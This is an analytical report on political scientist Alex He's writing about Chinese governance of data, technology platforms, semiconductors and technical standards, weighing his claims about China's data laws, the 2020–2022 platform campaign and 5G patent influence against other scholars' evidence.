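# Alex He on China's digital economy and AI governance

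## Who Alex He is and what he has written

Xingqiang (Alex) He is a political scientist who studies how the Chinese state governs data, technology companies, computer chips, technical standards and artificial intelligence. Since 2014 he has worked at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada, whose funders include the Canadian and Ontario governments and its founder, Jim Balsillie. He turned to technology fairly late in his career, after studying China's place in the world economy and its relations with the United States. In his later work, he keeps returning to a question from those years about who makes economic policy in Beijing and what they are trying to achieve.

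The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, outlines his career in a one-page biography, *Alex He* (2022). He took his doctorate in international politics at the Graduate School of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy in Beijing, and spent part of 2004 as a visiting student at the University of Hong Kong. He taught at Yuxi Normal University in Yunnan province, then became a senior fellow and associate professor at CASS's Institute of American Studies, where he worked on explaining the United States. He held a guest fellowship in Macau (2008–2009) and spent a year at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington (2009–2010) before moving to Canada. He has since spent more than a decade explaining China to readers in North America.

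His main works, in order, and the question behind each:

- *A History of China-U.S. Relations* (2009), a book with co-authors. How did dealings between the two countries develop?
- *The Dragon's Footprints* (2016), a book that CIGI's own press published in English and that also has a Chinese edition. What part does China play in global economic governance through the G20, the forum of the largest economies?
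- *Top-level Design for Supremacy* (2020), the last of three papers on Chinese decision making. How has Xi Jinping gained control of economic policy, and through which institutions?
- A 2021 paper on semiconductors. How far can state policy close China's gap in chipmaking?
- *Statement for the Record Before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (January 2022). Who makes China's economic policy, on what information, and with what ideas?
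- *The Digital Silk Road and China's Influence on Standard Setting* (April 2022). Do Chinese investments abroad give China more say over the specifications that let products from different makers work together?
- A 2023 paper on data, the source of his term "state-centric data governance". Whom do China's data rules restrain, and whom do they leave free?
- Three reports on CIGI's yearly workshops about Chinese digital governance, among them CIGI's *Digital Governance in China* (2023), on the first meeting, and the third, by He, Kalash and Samson (2025), also under the title *Digital Governance in China*. What did the invited specialists think of the latest developments?
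- *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, a commentary he wrote after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Will Chinese companies go on releasing their best models for anyone to download?

### From the G20 to chips and data

The biographical notes in these works show when He's listed research fields changed. In January and April 2022, he was a research fellow whose fields were the G20, China and global economic governance, Chinese domestic politics as it bears on foreign economic policy, and Canada–China relations. None concerned technology. By the 2023 CIGI report, he was a senior fellow, and "digital governance in China" was listed first. His papers on chips and standards were published before the notes listed that field.

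His writing on economic policy shows how he came to write about technology. The case study in the 2020 paper is what Xi calls supply-side structural reform, a programme that began in 2015 with five tasks: cut excess capacity in industries such as coal and steel, reduce the stock of unsold housing, reduce debt, lower companies' costs, and strengthen the economy's weak areas. In the 2022 statement, He describes the results as limited successes with heavy costs. The focus then moved to the last task, and from 2017 the government broadened "weak areas" to include robotics, semiconductors, aviation, new materials and information technology, so following the reform came to involve reading about technologies such as chips.

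In April 2018 the United States banned sales of American components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and later restricted the larger firm Huawei. Alex He calls this China's "sputnik moment", when much of the elite saw that the country's technology boom depended on foreign suppliers. In his reading, the urgency was new, though he does not claim that Chinese leaders had ignored core technologies before. As evidence he cites the wording of Liu He, then Xi's chief economic adviser, who by late 2021 was writing that innovation had become a matter of survival as well as development.

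His work on the G20 still informs his later writing. In the same statement he treats China's part in the G20 as one product of the "reform and opening-up" doctrine, along with its membership of the World Trade Organization and its application to join the trans-Pacific trade pact. When a new Chinese-led body for AI cooperation appeared in 2026, he compared it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the New Development Bank, two international lenders that China helped create. He tends to see Chinese technology diplomacy as a continuation of Chinese economic diplomacy, which is reasonable given his background, though an engineer or a lawyer would probably approach it differently.

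### Who decides in Beijing

The 2022 statement contains a good rough outline of China's political institutions for readers new to the subject. He wrote it for a hearing on Communist Party decision making. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision Making and 20th Party Congress* (2022) lists it among the written statements for the record, so he did not testify in person.

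China has parallel Party and state hierarchies, and the Party's is senior. The Politburo and the smaller Politburo Standing Committee, at the top of the Party, settle the largest questions. The Party's Central Committee then approves their decisions, usually as a rubber stamp in He's judgment. The State Council, China's central government, carries out the Party's decisions and runs daily affairs through its ministries.

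The "central leading groups" are Party bodies that sit between the two hierarchies and coordinate policy across ministries. They are key to his account of Xi. In *Top-level Design for Supremacy* he describes them as the backbone of "top-level design", Xi's name for treating economic, political, cultural, social and ecological reform as a single system and steering it from the centre. His clearest example is the group for financial and economic affairs. The premier, who heads the State Council, had by custom chaired it since the 1980s, but Xi had taken the chair by June 2014, and the group became a full commission in March 2018. These changes moved formal authority over economic decisions from the premier to Xi.

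The making of a five-year plan shows the parts at work:

1. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, organises a mid-term review of the current plan, to which every ministry and local government contributes.
2. The same agency leads the early research and writes a first outline, known as "the basic thought".
3. The Party's financial and economic commission takes over and sets up a drafting group, usually under the premier, which does its own field research and writes a proposal.
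4. After the Politburo and its Standing Committee have seen the draft, it goes out for comment to Party departments, governments at all levels, the military, retired leaders, the eight small parties that the Communist Party permits, business people and economists.
5. The drafters revise it several times before a plenary meeting of the Party approves it.

He concludes from all this consultation that the information reaching the leadership is "basically reliable". This seems to me the weakest inference in the statement if he means the information is accurate.

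Many people supply information to the process, but that doesn't mean they report bad news. Local officials who report on their own performance have reasons to leave it out.

His judgment about personnel was better. In his account, Xi puts people he trusts in charge of the institutions that matter. In January 2022, Alex He named He Lifeng, then head of the planning agency, as a possible successor to Liu He as economic adviser and vice premier. He Lifeng became a vice premier in March 2023.

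Two other bodies recur throughout his work on technology. One is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whose job includes helping the digital sector grow. The Party's economic commission collects information from MIIT and other ministries when it drafts plans. The other is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which oversees online content, data security and AI services offered to the public. According to the first CIGI workshop report, tight regulation is likely to continue because Beijing is preoccupied with national security and because the CAC is not responsible for developing the sector it regulates, a task that falls to MIIT and the Ministry of Commerce. This is plausible, since an agency held responsible for security failures but not for lost growth has little reason to be lenient.

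### What he works from

He relies heavily on public documents, many of them in Chinese. The standards paper, for example, which is about the Digital Silk Road (the digital part of China's Belt and Road programme of overseas investment), begins with government announcements: the Belt and Road road map of March 2015, an action plan on shared standards that October, the first national plan for standards that December, Xi's speeches at the Belt and Road forums of 2017 and 2019, and an MIIT document of November 2018. He uses these to date a change in priorities. The 2015 action plan was mainly about transport, electricity and energy, and standards for 5G, AI and cloud computing became a priority only after the Digital Silk Road began in 2017.

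Documents like these are good evidence of the leadership's goals but not of whether it achieves them. Official reports of results also need to be read with care. He reports, for example, that by 2021 China had worked with Belt and Road countries and led the setting of 682 international standards in fields such as Chinese medicine, smart grids and shipping. The figure comes from the Standardization Administration of China, which is responsible for promoting those standards, and it does not measure how many companies use them.

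He also devotes about ten of the paper's two dozen pages to what Chinese companies have done abroad, in 5G networks, facial recognition, data centres, undersea cables and other fields, and he considers their patents and their influence in international standards organisations. This evidence allows him to conclude that China's ambitions exceed its means. He is fairly candid about gaps in the evidence. Writing about supply-side reform in 2022, he notes that a group of well-known Chinese economists had been advocating something with a similar name since 2013, but that there is little evidence connecting them with Xi's policy.

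Even careful use of this method is limited, because public texts record what the Party has decided to publish, and the arguments that came before are mostly lost. For example, when Alex He traces top-level design to Liu He's background in information science, he can say only that Liu "is believed" to be the source.

### His own papers and the workshop reports

Alex He gives his own judgments in the papers, the statement and the commentary, but not in the workshop reports, which also have his name on them and look much like the papers.

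CIGI held the first workshop, on data, AI and digital trade, online on 28 November 2022, with specialists from Canada, China, Europe, Singapore and the United States. He wrote the report with Robert Fay, who then ran CIGI's work on the digital economy. In their introduction they warn readers not to take it as a consensus of those present, or as the opinion of any one person or institution. A notice at the front attributes the report's opinions to the authors, but CIGI prints that wording in its publications generally, so the more specific statement in the introduction is the better guide.

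The contents support this. One key takeaway is that "crackdown" is a misleading word for China's treatment of the digital economy, because the government badly wants the sector to grow. Another is that crackdowns in the name of national security will continue. Both points may be partly true, and a skilful author could reconcile them, but together they read like the remarks of two different speakers, so attributing either to He would be a guess.

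The third report requires even more caution. It covers a meeting on 19 November 2024 about generative AI and digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He and colleagues include direct advice, including a call for Western governments to study Chinese research on brain-inspired AI. One such sentence uses "we" as its subject without naming a speaker, so a reader could easily take "we" to mean the three authors: He, CIGI's research director S. Yash Kalash and its president Paul Samson.

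The report came out in 2025, but the discussion took place in November 2024, two months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The report includes an editorial note about this timing. Its comparisons of Chinese and American models therefore describe the field as specialists saw it before that release. He gives his own view of Chinese AI after DeepSeek in the 2026 commentary, where he argues under his own name that China's openness with its models is real but may not last once it has caught up.

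## How China governs data and technology companies

In *State-Centric Data Governance in China* (2023), Alex He argues that Chinese data policy pursues economic growth and national security together, and that both goals weaken the protection of personal information. Companies face strict rules on how they handle people's data, while the government keeps what he calls "mostly unfettered" access to it.

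China's government clearly wants growth and security, as most governments do. The claim about privacy is more contentious, because in 2021 China passed a privacy law that closely resembles the European Union's. The thesis holds only if that law restrains companies much more than it restrains the state.

### Data as an economic resource

China's State Council declared data a factor of production in 2020, according to The Diplomat's *Big Ideas From Recent Trends in China's Data Governance* (2023). This put data alongside land, labour, capital and technology as a basic input to the economy. Officials who see unused data as a waste, like unfarmed land, will want companies to pool, price and sell it. In *State-Centric Data Governance in China*, Alex He describes data as the crucial input in official plans to digitize traditional industries.

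The Institute for China-America Studies (ICAS), a think tank in Washington, traces the framework for China's data market to a December 2022 guideline known as the "Twenty Data Measures". Cory (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the guideline's main mechanism is to separate three rights: the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to run products built on it. So in principle a company can sell the use of its data before anyone has settled who owns it.

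The market has disappointed so far. China has more than 20 state-led data exchanges, but the first, in Guiyang, traded less than 5 million yuan annually before its restructuring. By mid-2023 the exchanges in Guiyang, Shenzhen and Guangzhou had each passed 1 billion yuan, while the government valued the whole data industry at 5.86 trillion yuan in 2024. Speakers at the 2022 CIGI workshop thought that companies had little reason to sell their data. Cory blames the security rules, because controls designed to keep data in place also stop it from circulating. His example is a district in Chongqing that suspended its first auctions of public data in December 2024. Lawyers who studied the failure blamed unclear rules on transfers and ownership, hidden compliance risks and undefined privacy boundaries.

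If Cory is right, pursuing security also reduces growth, and Alex He's formula makes the two goals sound more compatible than they are. The Chongqing case suggests that clearer privacy rules might have helped the market.

### The two laws of 2021

The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021. In the English text, DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), "data" means any record of information, electronic or not. The law sorts data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered or stole it. There are three grades:

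- Core national data concerns national security, the "lifelines" of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests.
- Important data is whatever ministries and regional governments list in their catalogues.
- Ordinary data is everything else.

Both goals in Alex He's thesis appear in the text. Article 7 provides for the free flow of data and a digital economy built on it, and Article 13 requires the state to promote security through development and development through security. Neither article sets a rule for when the two goals conflict, so officials have to decide.

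Regulators also have a lot of say over how data is graded. In November 2022, the CIGI workshop heard that ministries still had to write most of the catalogues. A national grading standard followed in March 2024, and guidelines for industrial data, covering chips and key software among other things, took effect in April 2025. Cory still finds "important data" so loosely defined that regulators can apply the label to commercial data after the fact.

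The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) took effect on 1 November 2021, two months after the Data Security Law. It protects individuals from harms such as telecoms fraud and data theft, whereas the Data Security Law protects the nation and the public interest. Alex He attributes the PIPL's drafting partly to the European Union's example and partly to louder demands at home. The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) has a separate section on how state agencies process personal information, but Alex He concludes that the law's promises are not credible against state power, citing Article 35 of the Data Security Law as one reason.

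### A ride-hailing company and the police

Suppose a ride-hailing company holds the trip records of 50 million passengers, with names, phone numbers, pick-up points, destinations and times. Under the Data Security Law, it must collect this data lawfully and respect any legal limits on its use. It must also run a security system covering every stage of handling, train its staff, watch for weaknesses, and promptly tell users and regulators about a leak.

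Some of the records may count as important data, for instance if they show who visits a defence ministry and when. The company must then also name someone responsible for security and send the authorities regular risk assessments that list the types and amounts of important data it handles. Rules from February 2025 add a compliance audit every two years for any firm with data on more than 10 million people. To list its shares abroad, the company must first file for a cybersecurity review, as must any firm with data on more than a million users.

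A city police bureau that wants one passenger's trip records can obtain them under Article 35 if it needs them to protect national security or investigate a crime. It must first follow "strict approval procedures" under state rules, and the company must cooperate. Article 38 limits state bodies to the data they need for their legal duties and requires them to keep personal details confidential.

The police face formal limits, but Article 35 names no approving body and mentions no court, and Article 6 makes the police themselves one of the regulators of data security. The penalties are also lopsided.

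| Conduct | Penalty under the Data Security Law |
|---|---|
| A company neglects its security duties | Fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million if it refuses to correct them or the consequences are serious |
| A company refuses to cooperate with the police under Article 35 | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| A company gives data to a foreign court or police force without Beijing's approval | Fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious |
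| A state body neglects its security duties | Sanctions "according to law" for the officials responsible, with no amount given |

This supports the thesis fairly well, but a legal right to data doesn't guarantee the ability to use it. According to the CIGI report, the government has tried for years to merge separate stores of police and surveillance data, and officials still complain that they cannot. A police bureau may be allowed to take the trip records but have no way to match them with another bureau's camera footage.

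Another difficulty with Alex He's two-goal model is that it puts both keeping data from hostile foreign powers and monitoring one's own citizens under national security. *Creating a state-led market*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), treats these as separate aims, security and surveillance, which compete with each other and with innovation and privacy in data policy. Alex He's grouping reflects how Beijing sees it, but a reader could easily miss that a government might protect data from foreign powers without monitoring its own citizens.

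### The campaign against platforms

Between late 2020 and mid-2022, Chinese regulators acted against almost all of the country's large internet companies. The campaign began with Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate, which was about to hold the world's largest share sale. On 24 October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of both companies, gave a speech criticising China's financial regulators for stifling innovation. The regulators halted the sale two days before trading was due to start. Andrew Collier, who wrote a book on the campaign, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Xi Jinping personally approved the decision.

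In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for making merchants choose between its sites and those of its rivals. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, although the CAC, the internet regulator, had wanted it to wait. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of Didi, and it soon blocked new sign-ups and had the app removed from stores. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, and in July the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan.

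Alex He presents platform regulation as an example of the dual goal. He does not seem to have published a separate commentary on the campaign, so the 2023 paper is the best guide to his view. The Didi case fits the dual goal best. The CAC was worried about foreign access to Chinese data, and it fined the company partly under two laws that had not yet taken effect when the review began. The maximum fine under the Data Security Law is 10 million yuan, so a penalty 800 times as large had to come mainly from the privacy law, which protects passengers, although the CAC believed the offence had begun with a foreign listing.

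Many observers saw the campaign instead as the Party bringing private wealth under political control. Ant is their best evidence, given Ma's speech and Xi's reported part in the decision. But the central bank had already published draft rules in September 2020 that would have put firms like Ant under its supervision, so the speech probably explains why the halt was so abrupt better than it explains the policy. Digital Asia Hub also noted at the time that a new regime might compel Ant to share its data with a state-owned entity under the central bank.

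The Alibaba fine looks more like ordinary competition policy. A rival, JD.com, had complained about the same practice in 2015 and sued over it in 2017. Until 2018 China divided antitrust work among three agencies with small staffs, which helps to explain the delay. European and American regulators were also pursuing large technology companies in those years. But the quality of the investigation is open to dispute. A critique on ProMarket, a website about competition policy, faults the authority for taking only about three months and for never explaining how a newer competitor, Pinduoduo, had become so strong in a market that Alibaba had supposedly closed off.

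Angela Huyue Zhang (2021), a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, offers a third explanation in *What Does Beijing Achieve from Regulating Its Big Tech?* She accepts that the competition concerns were legitimate but sees antitrust law as a flexible tool of industrial policy. China's internet giants had grown rich by connecting shoppers with merchants, and they had not developed foundational technologies such as advanced chips. Zhang cites an editorial in which the *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, told them to aim higher than selling cabbages. Antitrust law let Beijing impose enormous fines with little interference from courts, which gave companies good reason to invest where the government wanted.

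Platform Papers' *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship* summarises a study of 168 Chinese industries from 2020 to 2022, which compared 41 that were heavily exposed to the big platforms with 127 that were not. After new antitrust guidelines in 2021, monthly investment in the exposed industries fell by 22.66 per cent relative to the others, and the entry of new firms fell by 17.37 per cent. These figures fit Zhang's account but do not prove it, because they do not show that the money went into chips. They also overstate the total loss if some of the money moved into the comparison industries.

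Zhang's explanation seems the best of the three for the campaign as a whole, because it shows why Beijing would accept such losses in a sector it wanted to grow. It is also easy to reconcile with Alex He's, because hard technology serves both growth and security. Zhang (2021), in *Agility Over Stability*, adds that the sudden swing in policy itself created risks for investors and for financial stability.

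The workshop report objects to the word "crackdown", arguing that both 2021 laws promote the use of data and leave aside contentious questions such as ownership so that companies can start using it. Investors in Chinese technology, who lost more than $1 trillion, may disagree. The report also describes a "dual-track" system that punishes companies severely for abusing data but lets state bodies collect it mostly as they please, which is very close to He's own thesis.

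### One state, several agencies

Liu and Wang, in *One data state, two data logics* (2024), find two ways of thinking in Chinese policy, one that treats data as a strategic asset and one that treats it as a commons, a resource for shared use. Which of them prevails depends on the context. Liu and Wang reject the picture of "a monolithic top-down machine of control", and their finding qualifies the account so far, which has treated the state as a single actor with two goals. They call the chapter exploratory, but a good deal of evidence supports their general point. In Ant's case, for example, the securities regulator had rushed the share sale through in two months while the central bank was trying to rein the company in.

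Beijing announced the National Data Bureau in March 2023 and opened it that October under the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency. Jian Xu (2023), in *What does China's newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China*, counts about 15 government organisations that were already regulating data. The bureau coordinates the sharing and use of data, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) remains in charge of security. Xu sees this as a shift from stressing security alone to stressing security and development equally. The 2021 Data Security Law already contained both aims, so it may be more accurate to say that development now had its own agency.

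The new agency has had difficulties. Cory reports that in January 2026 the CAC drafted its own classification of financial data, which would override the central bank's. He takes this as a sign that the CAC will not leave development to others where security is at stake. He also cites 2025 research on the CAC's city-level branches, some of which prioritize surveillance while others prioritize the local digital economy.

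None of this refutes Alex He, whose 2023 paper also considers the institutions that govern data. Citizens can still have no means of resisting a divided state. Liu and Wang's argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a single plan, because some of what looks like a balance between growth and security may only be the result of agencies pursuing different aims.

### Looser export rules since 2024

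Foreign companies often encounter these rules when they try to send data out of China. They can export personal information through one of three routes: a security assessment by the CAC, a standard contract filed with regulators, or certification by an approved body. Under the 2022 rules, a company needed the assessment if it transferred data on more than 100,000 people. In March 2024 the CAC raised that threshold to 1 million and exempted several kinds of transfer, including transfers needed for online purchases and transfers of non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people. By June 2025 five free-trade zones had also published "negative lists" covering 17 sectors, and companies there can export any data not listed.

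Smaller firms have gained from this. The imaginary ride-hailing company would gain much less, since it has far more than a million users and the exemptions never apply to important data. Cory does not think the changes are commercially significant yet. He notes that in September 2025 the authorities penalised Dior for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval. Ruoxin Su (2025) likewise describes a system that puts security and sovereignty first and allows limited, conditional openness.

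China's domestic rules have become tougher. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allow fines of up to 10 million yuan for severe violations and up to 1 million for individuals. Article 3 now calls for "overall planning for development and security", as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025).

All of these changes fit Alex He's claim that Beijing has a dual goal of security and growth, but it is hard to imagine a change that wouldn't, because tightening a rule counts as security and loosening one counts as growth. The claim about privacy is easier to test. It would be weaker if Chinese courts began to block police requests for data, or if the CAC punished a ministry as it punished Didi. Cory reports nothing of the kind. In his account the obligations "run one way", from companies to the state, and none of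 the changes he lists affects Article 35.

Cory was writing partly as an advocate, urging Congress to adopt American digital trade rules, but he reports a legal reading that weakens his case. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" intelligence work, and American officials often cite it as proof that Chinese companies must spy on request. Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate doubts that the clause was meant to make anyone take an active part in gathering information. Cory answers that the exact limits of the duty matter little when no independent court can enforce them and no rule requires the state to disclose its requests. This is a good argument that the police could take the trip records if they wanted them, but much weaker evidence of how often they do, which the same secrecy makes very hard to find out.

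## China's ambitions in chips and technical standards

Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Beijing wanted its internet companies to invest in harder technology. Chips would have been an obvious candidate. In *China's techno-industrial development*, Alex He (2021) uses the chip industry as a case study of what state-led technology policy can achieve, and his verdict is mixed at best.

He credits China with noticeable progress over two decades. But the real breakthroughs in semiconductors came from private companies such as HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, and private companies also led the rapid advances in AI, big data and 5G. Innovation sponsored by the state did much worse, and China still lagged in most core technologies, including high-end chips. He gives four causes:

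- China's system of scientific research has long-standing problems.
- The state tries to catch up through campaigns, which reward officials for meeting short-term goals.
- Academic researchers and industry have weak links with each other.
- Policy has swung between buying technology on the market and developing it at home.

An official can announce a chip factory within one term in office, but learning to run it well takes much longer. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing is an example of this campaign problem. It had the Wuhan government's backing and aimed to rival the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but it failed. Fortune (2024) also reports scandals at the "Big Fund", the state's main investment fund for chips. In 2022 China's corruption watchdog announced investigations into the fund's head and the chief executive of the company managing its investments. Prosecutors later indicted the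 chief executive for bribery.

The comparison with HiSilicon is a little unfair to the state, though, because HiSilicon designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. Manufacturing needs enormously expensive factories and machines that few companies in the world can build, and a private firm might have struggled with that too. The pattern was still visible three years later. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, found that Chinese firms had made inroads in design and in older types of chip but lagged in chipmaking equipment.

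### Does the waste matter?

Several writers share Alex He's low opinion of the policy. Tiffert (2023), in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, blames the industry's poor profits on inefficiency, corruption, predatory pricing and the cost of foreign licences. A working paper from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes the slow progress to "fragmented authoritarianism", Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's term for a state whose agencies and local governments bargain over policy rather than carry out a single plan.

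*The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, describes the same fragmentation but reaches a more favourable conclusion. Because support is so diffuse, much of it goes to bad projects, but it also keeps many firms competing. Falling prices force entrepreneurs to innovate and cut costs. The capable firms win market share, and the central government eventually adopts them as national champions.

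The competition argument explains more of the record than He's four causes do, since it covers both Hongxin and the firms that outlasted it. In November 2025, Institut Montaigne's *China Trends #24* compared Chinese chip policy to a "relentless steamroller", which is hard to reconcile with the crippled state effort that He described in 2021. The argument probably works best for ordinary chips, which have many buyers. It is less convincing for the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, because only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

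Beijing seems to agree with He that links between researchers and industry are weak. CIGI's *Digital Governance* (2024), which summarises a December 2023 workshop, describes plans for a "whole-nation innovation system" to address these weak links, low public investment in basic research, and low research spending by large companies. In *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026) also find from Chinese-language sources that industrial policy concentrates on linkages, but these are links between types of industry that the government defines, such as "future industries", whose markets are still immature.

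### How investment abroad is meant to spread standards

A company that gets its patented invention into a technical standard can collect fees from everyone who uses the standard. In his 2022 paper on the Digital Silk Road, He quotes a Chinese industry saying that top-tier companies make standards, second-tier companies make technology and third-tier companies make products.

The Digital Silk Road is supposed to help as follows:

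1. Chinese companies build networks, data centres and other systems abroad, with diplomatic and sometimes financial help from Beijing, and use Chinese specifications.
2. China signs agreements on standards with the host countries. It had them with 28 countries and regions by 2017.
3. As more countries come to rely on Chinese technology, its use becomes what He calls a "fait accompli", which gives China leverage over those countries in international standards bodies.
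4. Chinese experts in those bodies, some of them committee chairs, propose the specifications as international standards.

Alex He's best example of the early steps is Turkmenistan, which began cooperating with China on standards in 2011 and registered 83 Chinese standards in 2014. A drilling company affiliated with China's state oil company then saved 15 per cent on its projects at the Galkynysh gas field. The rules for projects that received Chinese government aid were stricter. From 2008, these projects had to adopt Chinese standards in full, until Beijing relaxed the requirement in 2016.

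The fourth step is the difficult one. Bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and 3GPP, the consortium that writes mobile-phone standards, choose between competing proposals, and a project such as a gas field in Turkmenistan carries little weight in that choice. He also mentions more mundane obstacles, such as a shortage of proper English versions of Chinese standards and of experts who can discuss them with foreign engineers.

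China Standards 2035 is the long-term strategy behind these efforts. The national standards agency proposed it in 2018 with the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and the Party and the State Council issued the outline in 2021. It calls for research on standards in AI, quantum information, biotechnology and other fields, and for 50 national bases for innovation in standards. The strategy aims to make China a bigger participant in the existing system at least as much as a rival to it. One of its targets is an 85 per cent "conversion rate of international standards", which means bringing foreign standards into use in China.

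### Companies with their own plans

State-owned companies drove the earlier effort in transport and energy, but in He's account private companies took over after 2017 because they had the digital technology that Beijing now wanted to promote. Government officials had made the final decision to develop a Chinese standard for 3G, but for 5G they mostly coordinated the work of companies, especially Huawei.

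These companies cooperate with the state when it benefits them. They welcome its diplomatic support, but Alex He thinks they choose their markets for commercial reasons, and Huawei's contracts support this view. Of the 91 commercial 5G contracts it had signed by 2020, 47 were in Europe, 27 in Asia and 17 elsewhere. Huawei had gone first to places with the money and technology to use 5G, such as Germany and Britain, which were not the main targets of the Belt and Road programme. Alibaba and Tencent likewise built data centres abroad mainly for other Chinese companies operating there.

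Chinese companies don't always want each other's standards to win. In 2016, the 3GPP consortium chose error-correcting codes for 5G broadband. It picked polar code, on which Huawei held the most patents, for control signals, but gave the more important job of coding the data itself to an older method called LDPC. Engineers had tested LDPC for decades, and it was cheap because most of its essential patents had expired. According to He, no company, Chinese ones included, wanted Huawei to become another Qualcomm, the American firm known for its large patent fees.

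State-owned companies undermine the state's goals in a different way, by exaggerating. Officials at the industry ministry and China Mobile promoted TD-LTE, a version of 4G, as China's own innovation. He calls this a myth that benefited the ministry and the company economically and politically. His complaint about chip policy is similar, since in both cases officials earn credit for appearing to catch up.

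### The figures for 5G and connected devices

Alex He's strongest evidence of Chinese influence comes from 5G. The table uses figures he takes from IPlytics, a German patent-data company. A patent family is a set of filings for the same invention, and "declared" means the company itself has told a standards body that the patent may be relevant to 5G.

| Company | Declared 5G patent families | Families granted in at least one office | Contributions submitted to 5G standards | Engineers attending 5G meetings |
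|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 3,147 | 1,274 | 19,473 | 3,098 |
| Samsung | 2,795 | 1,728 | 4,573 | 2,142 |
| ZTE | 2,561 | 837 | 4,692 | 1,128 |
| LG | 2,300 | 1,415 | 2,578 | 1,096 |
| Nokia | 2,149 | 1,584 | 11,555 | 1,618 |
| Ericsson | 1,494 | 768 | 15,072 | 2,193 |
| Qualcomm | 1,293 | 831 | 5,994 | 1,701 |

Chinese companies made 33 per cent of the declarations, ahead of Korean companies with 27 per cent, European ones with 17 and American ones with 14. Huawei also leads in contributions and engineers, but it comes fourth in granted patents. Patent offices had granted about 40 per cent of its declared families, compared with 74 per cent of Nokia's. He expects Huawei's number to rise because many of its filings were recent. This is reasonable, although a company can also inflate its count by declaring patents of doubtful value.

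The most valuable patents are standard-essential patents, which anyone following the standard has to use. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many each one owns. Alex He cites three estimates of Huawei's share for 5G: 7.9 per cent (ranking it second), 9.4 per cent (third) and 19.4 per cent (first). All three are far above the 1 per cent Huawei held for 4G, but they don't amount to dominance, and He doesn't claim that they do.

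Chinese companies have also helped shape standards for the Internet of Things, the networks of connected devices such as water meters. Two competing standards, NB-IoT and LTE-M, connect devices that need little power and send little data. China prefers NB-IoT. Huawei made 41 per cent of the proposals that 3GPP approved for NB-IoT, and ZTE owned the second-most NB-IoT patents, after Nokia. The ITU recognised NB-IoT as part of its 5G standard in July 2020, and by August 2020 Chinese operators had built more than 830,000 base stations for it.

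North American operators mostly started with LTE-M. Alex He attributes this to 4G coverage, which explains the choice better than a split between two geopolitical camps. LTE-M is the easier choice where a region already has good 4G coverage, and NB-IoT is cheaper where it doesn't.

### Cameras without committees

In facial recognition, by contrast, the United States and the European Union still outweighed China in the international committees on AI and biometric standards, although Chinese companies were major suppliers. Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview together held a third of the world market for surveillance equipment, and Huawei had sold "smart city" systems, which often include surveillance, to more than 160 cities. SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, sat on China's national committees for AI and biometric standards. In the international committees, the United States had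 a leading position in running the secretariats, where standards are developed, while China had some seats in advisory groups.

He concludes that market share has not turned into influence. A likely reason is that cameras don't need a shared standard as much as phones do. Phones have to work with everyone else's network, so the phone industry has to agree on specifications, and the companies with the best engineers help shape them. A city can buy cameras and software from one supplier without checking whether they are compatible with the system in the next country.

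In electricity, by contrast, China has done better at setting standards than at exporting the technology. State Grid, a state-owned company, leads the world in ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power over thousands of kilometres with little loss. It had proposed 78 international standards of various kinds since 2009, and two international bodies had approved 42 of them. A Chinese national became president of one of those bodies, the International Electrotechnical Commission, in 2020. But exports went badly, apart from a project to carry power from Brazil's Belo Monte dam, probably because the lines are expensive and few countries need them urgently. Influence over standards therefore doesn't guarantee sales. The case also limits He's point about private companies, since a state firm did the standards work well here.

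### "Something to watch"

In April 2022 He judged China's progress in standards to be "something to watch but not worry about at this point". He thought it would be held back by limited technology, poor execution of policy, companies with their own interests, and strong foreign competition. His evidence supports this judgment when it comes to who writes the standards, since even in 5G, China's best field, Huawei had to compromise with its rivals.

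Speakers at CIGI's 2023 workshop disagreed over whether China was simply trying to become a rich country or was exporting authoritarianism through its technology. Alex He's committee figures can't settle this, because a government can use Chinese cameras to track its opponents whether or not an international body adopts a Chinese standard for them. He accepts that concerns about values are reasonable, especially where the buyers are not democracies, and says the effects depend on how the buying country is governed. His answer of "not worry" is about influence over standards and doesn't extend to surveillance.

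Most of his figures date from 2020 or earlier, before much of the pressure on Huawei to leave Western markets had taken effect, so they are a poor guide to its position in 2026.

### Export controls, as specialists saw them

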